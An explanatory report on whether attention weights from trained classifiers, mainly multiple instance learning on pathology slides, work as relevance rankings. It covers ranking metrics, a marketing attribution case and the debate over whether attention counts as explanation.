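# Attention Weights from a Trained Classifier as Relevance Scores for Ranking Input Items

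## How a classifier's attention weights become a ranking of items

An attention layer is a part of a neural network that gives each piece of an input a non-negative number, its attention weight, and then averages the pieces in proportion to their weights. A classifier with such a layer computes these weights as part of making a prediction. After training, people often sort the pieces by weight and treat the sorted list as a ranking by relevance. The pieces may be words in a review, patches of an image, cells in a tissue sample, passages in a document or features in a table. In this report, an item is one such piece, and an example is the collection of items that receives one label and one prediction.

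A typical case from cancer pathology uses CAMELYON16, a public set of 400 scanned microscope slides, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. In *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging*, Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2025) cut each slide into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and trained classifiers using only one label per slide, tumour or no tumour, with no labels for individual patches. The trained classifier still gives every patch an attention weight, so a pathologist can sort the patches by weight to get a list of the most suspicious places to look. The researchers compared heat maps of the weights with the true tumour areas, which they used only for this check, and found that high weights tended to fall on tumour. However, in one of the slides they show, none of the methods they compare marks the whole cancerous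 area, and the paper lists as a limitation that the average attention from their own method does not always estimate the patch labels accurately.

Their simplest attention classifier separated tumour slides from healthy ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.975 where guessing would score 0.5. That score doesn't measure how well the classifier ranks the patches within a slide, but many applied papers infer good ranking from good classification without testing it separately. *Breast cancer recurrence risk prediction based on MIL*, for instance, says its attention weights are computed "to quantify the relevance of each patch" to the diagnosis.

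### From item to weight to prediction

These classifiers are based on the design in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018). Its central operation is attention pooling, which replaces all the items of an example with one weighted average. For an example with m items, x₁ to xₘ, the computation has five steps.

The network first turns each item into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it:

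hᵢ = f(xᵢ)

In the tumour case, f begins with an image network that other researchers had trained on a very large number of tissue patches. This network converts each patch into 2,048 numbers, and a further layer, trained on the slide labels, reduces these to 512.

A small scoring network then gives each item vector a raw score, the attention logit:

eᵢ = w · tanh(V hᵢ)

Training sets the values in the matrix V and the vector w. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and the product with w reduces the result to a single number, positive or negative. Ilse and colleagues also propose a gated version, which multiplies the tanh term by a second learned term between 0 and 1 so that the scorer can represent more complicated relations. Both versions score an item from its own vector alone.

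The softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₘ))

Exponentiation makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights in the example sum to one. Three patches with logits 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The weights then serve to average the item vectors:

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ

The vector z represents the whole example. Its length is the same whether the slide contains two hundred patches or twenty thousand, and its value does not depend on the order of the patches.

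A final classifier converts z into a probability for the label:

p = g(z)

During training, an algorithm adjusts f, V, w and g together to bring p closer to the slide's label. Training uses no record of where the tumour is, so the scoring network learns to give tumour patches high logits only to the extent that this improves the slide-level prediction.

The softmax preserves order, so sorting the items in one example by weight gives the same ranking as sorting them by logit. It also makes the weights sum to one, whatever items are present. Sorting patches by weight therefore produces a "most suspicious" list for a healthy slide as well as for a cancerous one.

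Later designs change the steps before the average. In one variant that Castro-Macías and colleagues test, a transformer encoder compares every patch with every other and updates the item vectors before the attention layer scores them. Each hᵢ then contains information from the rest of the slide, so the weight used to rank patch i applies to a vector that also describes other patches.

### Multiple instance learning

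Multiple instance learning means training a classifier on labelled collections of items when nobody has labelled the items themselves. Its literature calls the collection a bag and the items instances. In the standard form every item has a hidden label yᵢ, either 1 or 0, and the label of the example is

Y = max(y₁, …, yₘ)

so an example is positive if at least one of its items is positive and negative if none is. A slide with a single tumour patch among ten thousand is a tumour slide. The attraction is economic. As *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists* explains, the diagnosis that a hospital has already reported can serve as the label, which spares experts the work of outlining every lesion by hand. The same structure turns up in drug research, where a molecule can fold into several shapes and has the desired effect if at least one of them binds to the target,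 and in brain scans, where a scan counts as showing a haemorrhage if any of its slices does.

Researchers adopted attention in this field partly because older ways of finding the positive items had problems. One approach trains a classifier to score each item and then combines the scores, so the items can be ranked directly by score. Ilse and colleagues cite earlier work that found these scores inaccurate and found that different methods disagreed about the same items. Another approach combines the item vectors and classifies the result, which tends to predict the example's label better but gives no item scores. Attention pooling takes this second approach and uses its weights as a substitute for the missing scores. Ilse and colleagues make this claim cautiously, writing that a weight "can be considered as a proxy" for an item score and that high weights should "ideally" go to the items that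 are likely to be positive.

Some problems don't follow the maximum rule. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built datasets in which an example is positive only if it contains items from two different populations. The datasets model tumours in which two communities of cells help each other grow. The researchers note that importance has no canonical definition in such a case. They counted both populations as important, and a different choice would have given the same ranking a different score.

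### What "relevant" can mean

The word "relevance" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a film review can help distinguish them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier findings about classifiers that learned to judge whether a review is favourable. When a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest of the text.

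For such a classifier, the rating reflects how much the model used each item. This is relevance to the model, and a ranking that reflects it is faithful. This relevance is specific to one trained network's parameters and can change when the network is retrained.

Relevance to the label is a property of the data, so an item can be informative about the label even if a given model doesn't use it. The rating is relevant, and so are words like "superb" and "tedious", because a classifier that never saw the rating could predict the verdict from those words.

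Relevance to a person or to another task depends on what the ranking is for, so neither the model nor the label determines it. For example, a reader who wants to know why a critic disliked a film needs the paragraph about the script, not the rating. Bastings and colleagues call highlights plausible if they look right to a human reader, and warn that plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness. In medical imaging, heat maps have shown that some classifiers relied on doctors' marks or tags in the picture. A ranking with such a mark at the top is faithful but useless as a guide to the disease.

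Testing a ranking usually requires relevance labels, a record of which items matter that is not used in training. The source of these labels determines which kind of relevance the test measures. In CAMELYON16, they come from an expert's outline of the tumour. A slide is positive exactly when it contains tumour, so relevance to the slide's label and relevance to the pathologist are nearly the same. Someone must still choose how much of a patch has to be tumour for it to count as relevant. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis*, count a patch as positive if at least 1% of its area lies inside the outline, so a patch that is almost entirely healthy tissue can count as relevant.

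An expert's outline of a tumour cannot show whether the model used the tumour. Bastings and colleagues addressed this problem for text by inserting made-up tokens into some of the training texts and letting those tokens determine the label. Classifiers trained on the mixture reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test texts whose labels followed the inserted tokens, while classifiers that had never seen the tokens in training scored 50%, no better than guessing. The trained model must therefore be using the inserted tokens, and a faithful ranking has to put them at the top. This method gives certainty about what the model uses, but it requires artificial evidence.

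### One example or a whole dataset

Attention weights rank the items within one example against each other. A slide's heat map is one such ranking. Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022), in *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, class finding an example's decisive items as local interpretability, because the answer holds for that particular input.

A global score is one number per item, or per type of item, for an entire dataset. A biologist needs a global ranking to find out which kinds of cell accompany a disease, and an analyst needs one to drop the least useful features from a table. Words and features recur across examples, so the scores for each one can be collected over the dataset. Because image patches do not recur, they have to be sorted into types before they can be ranked globally.

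*FOCUS* (2026), a study of brain and spinal tissue examined during surgery, first drew attention heat maps for individual slides. It then kept the 100 patches with the highest attention in each slide and assigned each patch to the nearest of a set of prototypes, which are typical patch appearances. If 40 of a slide's 100 patches were assigned to one prototype, the slide scored 0.4 on it. Finally, the study compared these scores across slides to find patch types associated with a molecular feature of the tumour. The attention weights determined which patches were counted, but their size did not matter within the top 100. Other researchers average the weights themselves over examples, which raises separate difficulties because the weights sum to one within each example.

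### Measures of a ranking

Most tests of attention rankings use a few measures. Suppose an example has m items, R of which are labeled relevant.

Precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked items that are relevant. Recall at k is the share of all R relevant items that appear among those k. A random ranking of m items has an expected precision of R/m at every k, and no ranking can exceed a precision of min(k, R)/k, because only R items are relevant. Bastings and colleagues set k to the number of planted tokens, one or two, so k equals R and precision and recall are equal.

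The chance level varies widely between datasets, so a precision is hard to interpret without it. Early and colleagues report that decisive items make up, on average, 27% of the items in images of colon tissue, 15% in photographs of objects and 8% in collections of handwritten digits. A precision of 0.3 is therefore barely above chance on the tissue images but almost four times the chance level on the digits.

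AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Haab and colleagues prefer AUROC for attention weights because the weights are not calibrated. A weight of 0.02 is large in an example with a thousand items but small in one with ten, so any fixed cut-off between important and unimportant items would be arbitrary. AUROC does not require one. AUROC is also used to measure how well a classifier separates positive from negative examples, as in the 0.975 above, so Haab and colleagues call the item-level version IAUC.

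NDCG@n, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives the most credit for relevant items near the top. Let rel(i) be 1 if the item at rank i is relevant and 0 if it is not. The score is

NDCG@n = [rel(1)/log₂2 + rel(2)/log₂3 + … + rel(n)/log₂(n+1)] / IDCG

where IDCG is the value of the bracket when all the first n items are relevant. A relevant item earns 1 at rank 1, about 0.63 at rank 2, 0.5 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect ranking reaches 1 provided n is no larger than R. Early and colleagues use a variant in which rel(i) is −1 for an item that counts against the class in question. Their scores can therefore fall below zero, and one should not compare them directly with scores from the ordinary version.

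Deletion tests need no relevance labels. The removal effect of an item is the change in the classifier's output when it runs without that item. If a ranking is faithful, deleting its highest items should change the prediction more than deleting the same number at random. Li and colleagues ran this test on a classifier that separated tumour slides from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.973. Deleting the top 10% of patches lowered the AUROC to 0.835, while deleting as many random patches lowered it only to 0.961. Keeping only the top 10% gave 0.903. They ranked the patches by a patch-level output of their network, not by attention weights, so these results illustrate the test but don't show that attention weights give a faithful ranking.

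Early and colleagues extend the test to the entire ranking. They delete items one at a time from the top, record how far the output has fallen after each deletion, and average these drops. They then subtract the average result for ten random orderings. This measure, AOPC-R, counts every part of the ranking equally, whereas NDCG@n emphasizes the top. It is slow because each deletion requires another run of the classifier, and they did not attempt it on the tissue images, which averaged 264 patches each.

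Multiple instance classifiers suit deletion tests well because they accept examples of any size. A classifier with a fixed number of inputs needs either retraining or a stand-in value for the deleted item, and the stand-in can produce an input unlike anything in the data. With either kind of classifier, deleting an item the model used may change nothing if other items carry the same evidence. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, searched slides of breast tissue for small groups of patches that could each preserve the classifier's decision alone, with a loss of at most 0.05 in probability. In 73% of the slides, they found two or more such groups with no patch in common. They therefore test both whether a group is sufficient, meaning the prediction survives when only that group remains, and whether it is necessary, meaning the prediction changes when the group is removed. If a slide has two interchangeable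 tumour areas, each may be sufficient without being necessary.

### A worked example

If 4 of 20 items are relevant and a ranking places 3 of them in its top 5, its precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.6. A random ranking would average 4/20, or 0.2, and the maximum is 4/5, or 0.8, because only four items are relevant. Recall at 5 is 3/4, or 0.75.

About one random ranking in 31 would match or beat this result. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 items from 20. Of these, 480 contain exactly three relevant items (4 ways to pick the three, times 120 ways to pick two of the 16 irrelevant items), and 16 contain all four. The probability of three or more is therefore 496/15,504, or about 0.032. A researcher with a hundred such examples should expect about three to look this good by luck, which is one reason to judge a method by its average over many examples rather than by a few chosen heat maps.

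Precision and recall at 5 ignore the order within the top five and everything ranked lower. The other measures take both into account, as three rankings with the same precision show.

| Ranks of the four relevant items | Precision at 5 | Recall at 5 | AUROC | NDCG@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 11 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 3, 4, 5, 11 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 1, 2, 4, 20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

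Moving the early hits down by a place or two more than halves NDCG@4 but lowers AUROC only slightly. Dropping the fourth relevant item from rank 11 to last place lowers AUROC considerably and does not change NDCG@4. A pathologist who will inspect only the first few patches should therefore use precision at a small k or NDCG, while someone who must not miss any tumour should use recall and AUROC.

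### Three positions

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights should be used to rank items. Ilse and colleagues use the weights as they are, reading high weights as a guide to the items that trigger the label. Another view is that the weights are not importance scores because, as Li and Su argue, training optimises attention for classification and not for identifying the patches that support the diagnosis. A third view is that the weights become usable after a correction. Li and Su's remedy is close to this. They train an additional selector, which shifts the attention logits in attention-based classifiers, and take the evidence from the patches it selects.

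## The case that attention weights are usable relevance scores

Researchers who rank items by raw attention weights start from the fact that the weights are part of the calculation that produced the prediction. In attention pooling, an item with a weight of 0.4 supplies 40% of the average that the final classifier receives, and an item with a weight of zero supplies nothing. Many other relevance scores come from a second procedure run on the finished classifier, such as deleting items one by one.

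If the final classifier is linear, its score also splits exactly into one part per item. Let cᵢ be the score it would give if item i's vector were the whole average. The score for the example, before conversion into a probability, is then

s = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₘcₘ

The term aᵢcᵢ is item i's contribution. Ranking by weight works to the extent that aᵢ is large where the whole product is large.

The weights are also cheap. The classifier computes them anyway, and training it requires no item labels.

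### Why training favours predictive items

The same sum gives a reason to expect large weights on useful items. When the logit of item i changes slightly, the score changes at the rate

∂s/∂eᵢ = aᵢ(cᵢ − s)

In a positive example, training pushes the example's score s up, so it tends to raise the logits of items whose own score is above s and lower the others. Suppose three items have equal weights and scores of 3, 0 and −1. Then s is 0.67 and the three rates are 0.78, −0.22 and −0.56, so weight moves to the first item. In a negative example the directions reverse, and the item scoring −1 gains weight. All items share one scoring network, so the actual change in a logit also depends on the other items in the training data.

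This mechanism requires item scores to become informative before the attention weights change. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers built on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learn in that order. They took the word with the highest attention in each text and checked whether it was among the 5% of words whose vectors alone would give the correct label the highest probability. It was in 60% of IMDB film reviews and 63% of newsgroup posts, where chance was 5%, but in only 25% of the shorter texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where chance was 8%. They then trained a classifier with its attention frozen at equal weights. Its word-level predictions agreed with the ordinary classifier's attention in 53% of the film reviews and 65% of the newsgroup posts, so a classifier can learn what individual words indicate without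 learned attention weights. Snell and colleagues call their argument heuristic and give a counterexample to it.

Newer work proves the result for simple cases. In *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) study a task in which a string of symbols is positive if it contains one particular symbol, which is not given to the learner in advance. This matches the maximum rule of multiple instance learning. They prove that a one-layer transformer learns the task if training takes one step on the output layer, one on the attention layer, and then continues on the output layer. The trained model puts nearly all its attention weight on the decisive symbol whenever it is present. When training starts from equal weights, it fails for at least some choices of the symbol if the attention step comes first or if only one layer is trained.

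Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a similar result for text. They assume that each text has exactly one decisive word, which occurs only in texts with that label, and that every other word is equally common under both labels. If training settles in a fixed direction, attention selects all the decisive words. It may also select some irrelevant words unless the data meet a further condition.

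Both proofs assume that one item decides the label and the others carry no information. A slide with a single small tumour fits this assumption better than a film review does. However, Wu and colleagues also trained their model on IMDB and Yelp reviews, which break the assumption, and found the same pattern: the more unevenly a word was divided between favourable and unfavourable reviews, the higher its attention score. This held for both favourable and unfavourable words, so "superb" and "tedious" can both rank high, and the weight doesn't show which verdict a word supports. Wu and colleagues note that their theory covers only how often words occur, not how they depend on each other.

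### Attention pooling in 2018

Ilse and colleagues wanted a classifier that also finds "key instances", the items that trigger an example's label. They claim in the abstract that attention "provides insight into the contribution of each instance to the bag label". On five older benchmark datasets, their classifier was about as accurate as the best existing methods. They then tested it on collections of handwritten digits, labeled positive if they contained at least one 9. With 50 training collections of about 100 digits each, the attention classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 on new collections. A network that scored each digit separately and took the maximum reached 0.543, barely better than guessing. With 500 training collections, both were nearly perfect.

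Their last tests used two sets of pathology images. One had 100 images of colon tissue with 22,444 marked cell nuclei. An image was positive if it contained at least one epithelial cell, the type from which colon cancer develops. The attention classifier labeled 90.4% of the images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the network that took the maximum of separate patch scores.

Ilse and colleagues support the ranking itself only with pictures, since their tables report only how well the networks classified whole examples. In a collection of 13 digits, the network highlighted every 9. In the colon images, they multiplied each patch by its weight and found "substantial matching" with the epithelial patches, while the network with separate patch scores tended to pick out only a few of them. They concluded that the weights can "create a reliable heatmap". However, they had first rescaled the weights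 so that the largest in each image became 1, which makes the top patch equally bright in every image, however small its original weight.

Castro-Macías and colleagues still describe the attention value as a measure of importance that can stand in for the unknown item label. Two papers from 2026 are less favourable. *Aligning Cellular Sheaves with Classifier Attention for Interpretable Weakly-Supervised Pathology Localization* reports that ordinary attention pooling reaches a patch-level AUROC of only 0.717 on CAMELYON16, although slide classification on that dataset is now close to its ceiling. A tumour patch therefore outranks a healthy one about 72% of the time, which is useful for deciding where to look first but far from reliable. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* notes that staining artefacts and dataset biases can also produce high attention,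 so a high score is not statistical evidence that a patch differs from normal tissue.

### A word-weight model from 2016

Two years before attention pooling reached multiple instance learning, Sheikh, Illina and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Word Importance with the Neural Bag-of-Words Model*, trained weights in one classifier and reused them in another. The ordinary neural bag-of-words model averages the vectors of a text's words and classifies the average. Sheikh and colleagues gave each word a learned weight:

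αᵢ = sigmoid(vᵢ · a)

z = (α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) / m

Here vᵢ is the vector of word i, a is a learned vector, and the sigmoid maps their product to a number between 0 and 1. These weights don't have to sum to one, so they are not attention weights in the strict sense. A word has the same weight in every text, so the weights give a single ranking of the vocabulary. In a model for film reviews, words such as "a", "on" and "there" received the lowest weights, while "staid" and "inflated" received higher ones.

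The researchers then represented each review by the weights of its words and used these as features for a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. They compared the result with tf-idf, a standard formula that uses no labels and scores a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The data were 50,000 IMDB reviews, half of them for testing, and 10,662 sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes.

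| Word features in the support vector machine | IMDB accuracy | Rotten Tomatoes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 88.3% | 76.3% |
| tf-idf | 88.6% | 77.1% |
| Normalised presence or absence of the word | 87.8% | not reported |

The learned weights came close to tf-idf but did not beat it. The test is also weak, because a support vector machine learns its own coefficient for each word and can make up for a poor weight. On IMDB, recording only which words occur came within 0.8 percentage points of tf-idf.

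A second comparison kept the neural model but replaced its learned weights with fixed tf-idf values. Accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.6% on IMDB and from 80.5% to 79.4% on Rotten Tomatoes, and Sheikh and colleagues concluded that the learned weights are informative. But the model with no word weights had already reached 89.0% and 79.0%, so on IMDB the learned weights improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. In these experiments, the learned weights did not reduce the classifier's accuracy and sometimes improved it, but the experiments didn't test whether the highest-ranked words are the relevant ones. Wu and colleagues' 2025 plots for IMDB come closer to testing this, since they compare each word's attention score with how strongly the word is associated with the label.

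### Marketing credit at LinkedIn

*LiDDA* (Bencina, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn uses attention weights to decide how much credit each advertisement or email deserves for a conversion, such as a customer opening an account or posting a job. The classifier predicts whether a customer's path will end in a conversion. Its input items are touchpoints, such as opening an email or clicking an advertisement, and it also receives information about the person and their company.

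To assign credit, the system adds up each touchpoint's attention weights over all attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights, and divides by the total for the path:

creditᵢ = aᵢ / (a₁ + … + aₘ)

A touchpoint with a credit of 0.3 receives 30% of the conversion. LiDDA uses self-attention, in which touchpoints attend to each other, and passes the whole output to the classifier without averaging it into one vector. The exact sum at the start of this section therefore doesn't apply. Bencina and colleagues used a single attention layer to limit how much information mixes between touchpoints. An earlier version with a recurrent network under the attention layer gave too much credit to the last touchpoints.

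They tested whether the weights matter by shuffling them within each path at prediction time. Over 30 training runs, the median AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.928. So the predictions depend on which touchpoint has which weight, but the classifier keeps most of its performance when the weights are shuffled.

They also compared attention credit with incremental propensity, which measures a touchpoint's credit by how much adding it to the path raises the predicted probability of conversion.

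| Channel | Incremental propensity | Attention credit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| B | 52.3% | 53.4% |
| C | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| D | 3.8% | 1.5% |

Bencina and colleagues call the differences negligible. The two methods rank the channels in the same order, and no share differs by more than three percentage points, so a manager who needs only rough channel totals could use either. But attention gives channel D less than half the credit that the other method gives it.

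The methods could produce this agreement while crediting different touchpoints. Suppose attention gives an email 90% of the credit in one path and 10% in another, and incremental propensity gives it 10% and 90%. Each method gives email half the total, even though their scores differ widely in both paths. A channel with many touchpoints will also get a large total under almost any rule. The table has no column for credit split equally among touchpoints, which would show how much of the agreement comes from counts alone. Bencina and colleagues observed that incremental propensity tends to favour early touchpoints, because the predicted probability levels off as a path grows.

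Both columns also come from the same model, so they can't show what would have happened without the advertising. To measure that, LinkedIn ran three experiments that withheld selected emails from a random group of members. Bencina and colleagues compared the share of conversions due to those emails with the attention credit and with the model's removal effect. The removal effect is the relative fall in predicted conversions when they deleted the emails from the paths.

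| Test | Experiment (95% interval) | Attention credit | Removal effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% (1.5 to 20.0) | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% (3.4 to 24.8) | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% (2.1 to 27.7) | 15.2% | 9.5% |

Attention credit was closer than removal effect to the experimental estimate in all three tests. This directly supports using the weights in practice, since it compares them with real behaviour, but the intervals are too wide to distinguish the two methods. In the table, attention credit and removal effect also differ by about five points in each test and rank the tests differently. The close match between channel totals did not carry over to particular sets of emails.

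Speed is a clearer advantage. On 8,000 paths, LiDDA produced its credits in about 2 seconds, while CausalMTA, a competing system that measures how each step changes the predicted outcome, took about 370.

### Attention probes on language models

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a language model, usually to detect some property of a text. The model produces one vector per token, a word or piece of a word, and a simple probe either averages these vectors or uses only the last. In 2025 EleutherAI, a research group, published a probe that learns which tokens to use. For a token at position t with vector hₜ, each attention head computes

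eₜ = q · hₜ + b t

where training sets q and the position term b. The softmax turns these logits into weights. The head also computes a value for each token, v · hₜ, and the probe's output is the sum of weight times value over all tokens and heads. With one head, this is the exact sum from the start of the section. EleutherAI set q to zero at the start, so training began with no preference among tokens based on their content.

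The group tested the probes on vectors from Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, two small language models. Probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging, while those with one head had mixed results. On other datasets where last-token probes beat averaging, attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested a one-head attention probe on the larger Llama-3.3-70B. EleutherAI reports that it did at least as well as other types of probe.

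EleutherAI used the attention weights to interpret what a probe had detected. In a set of short biographies, a one-head probe attended to words related to gender, and the group calls such patterns "sometimes illuminating". It did not check the weights against labels showing which words were relevant. Adding heads generally improved accuracy, but it also spread the weights more evenly over the text and gave each head its own ranking, so the most accurate probes are harder to interpret. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also uses several heads, which it applies after a small network transforms each token's vector.

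*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the weights more narrowly. It shows each token's weight in a sycophantic example, averaged over three training runs, and treats a larger weight as a larger share of the pooled representation. That is true by construction, but a token with a large weight hardly affects the output if its value is near zero.

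### What the view requires

Using weights as relevance scores assumes that items with higher weights contribute more. In the sum at the start of this section, an item with a weight of 0.6 and a score of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while an item with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 2 contributes 0.4. Ranking by weight puts these two items in the wrong order. The argument from training is a reason to expect such cases to be uncommon, but it doesn't rule them out.

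The ranking must also be stable. If retraining the same classifier on the same data reorders the items, the weights reflect the training run more than the data. LiDDA's channel-level results were stable over five runs, with one channel receiving 82.6% of the credit, within a margin of 0.1 percentage points. They were less stable when the inputs changed. Removing the dates of touchpoints lowered the AUROC only from 0.990 to 0.984, but it changed the channel shares by about seven percentage points (root mean square).

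Finally, anyone who adds or averages weights over examples assumes that equal weights mean equal relevance in every example. LinkedIn assumes this when it totals credit over paths, as do analysts who average attention over a dataset to rank its features. People who rank items within a single example don't need this assumption. They include a pathologist who sorts the patches of one slide and someone who ranks the passages retrieved for one question by the attention of the model that reads them.

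## The case that attention weights are not importance scores

Sceptics rely on experiments in which items with high attention weights had little effect on the prediction. The original experiments date from 2019, when heat maps of attention weights were a common way to explain text classifiers, and most of them tested recurrent networks. Other researchers disputed them almost immediately.

### Agreement with other importance scores

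In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for treating attention weights as a faithful explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

Their main classifier was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from every other word. An attention layer then scored and averaged these vectors, much as in Ilse and colleagues' design. For comparison, they trained a simpler averaging classifier that computes each word's vector from that word alone. The tasks were seven binary text classification tasks, four question-answering tasks and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

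They compared attention with two other scores. The gradient score measures how fast the output changes when the input for one word changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the removal effect of the word. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order. The ranges below cover the results for different predicted classes.

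| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | Averaging classifier: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts, hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
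| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

In the BiLSTM, attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and hardly at all on the newsgroup posts. Gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the weak agreement, because it mixes information from different words before the attention layer weights them.

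The averaging classifier's figures are better partly because, with attention held fixed, the gradient for a word has that word's attention weight as a factor, so the two scores tend to rise together. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove a similar formula for a one-layer attention classifier and give it as a partial explanation of such correlations. But the averaging classifier's attention also agreed better with leave-one-out scores, by about 0.375 on average.

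Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither comparison score in this test is a ground truth. They also acknowledge that τ counts every pair of words, so in a long text the order of hundreds of irrelevant words can hide good agreement about the important ones. They argue that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores. That argument is reasonable for whole rankings, but they concede that attention may still agree strongly with the other scores on the top few words. Someone who reads only the top of the list therefore needs a different test.

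### Different weights with the same prediction

To test their second condition, Jain and Wallace left the word vectors unchanged and altered only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the BiLSTM gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive, with high attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights typically changed this output by only 0.006.

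They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

maximise the distance between new and original weights, with the output changing by at most 0.01

For question answering, Jain and Wallace allowed the output to change by up to 0.05. They measured the distance between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. In many texts, they found alternative weights whose distance from the originals was close to the maximum. For the negative review, an alternative set emphasized "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output of 0.01. They conclude that a heat map highlighting "waste" cannot establish that this word was responsible for the output.

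The main exception was a classifier that looked for diabetes in hospital notes. When it predicted diabetes, moving the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify these patients almost with certainty, so attention has to stay on those words. A slide with one small tumour is a similar case.

When several items have similar vectors, it is easy to find different attention weights that give the same output. Suppose three items would score 2, 2 and −1 on their own. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a study that found the vectors within an LSTM to be highly similar to one another, which would make such swaps common in recurrent classifiers.

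### Adversarial models trained end to end

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the trained scoring network and chose new ones for each text, so they did not show that any single model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, since attention may provide "an explanation; not the explanation".

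They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training the same BiLSTMs with equal weights on every word. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the newsgroup posts, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, and on a second news dataset from 0.964 to 0.960. They excluded both from further tests because they could learn little about what attention is for from a classifier that does equally well without it. Jain and Wallace had also found their lowest correlations between attention weights and gradients on the newsgroup posts. But on the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

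They then trained complete adversarial models. Each one learned to copy the predictions of an ordinary model while moving its attention away from that model's attention:

loss = difference between predictions − λ × difference between attention weights

A larger λ rewards more distant weights. Because one set of parameters has to work for every text, this is much harder than finding new weights for each text separately.

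In the final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the resulting weights help another classifier. They trained a word-level network, which sees each word without its neighbours, and imposed fixed attention weights on it. The table gives their results for λ = 0.001.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the ordinary BiLSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| F1 of the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
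| Distance between their weights (maximum 0.69) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| F1 of the word-level network with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| F1 with the ordinary BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| F1 with the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

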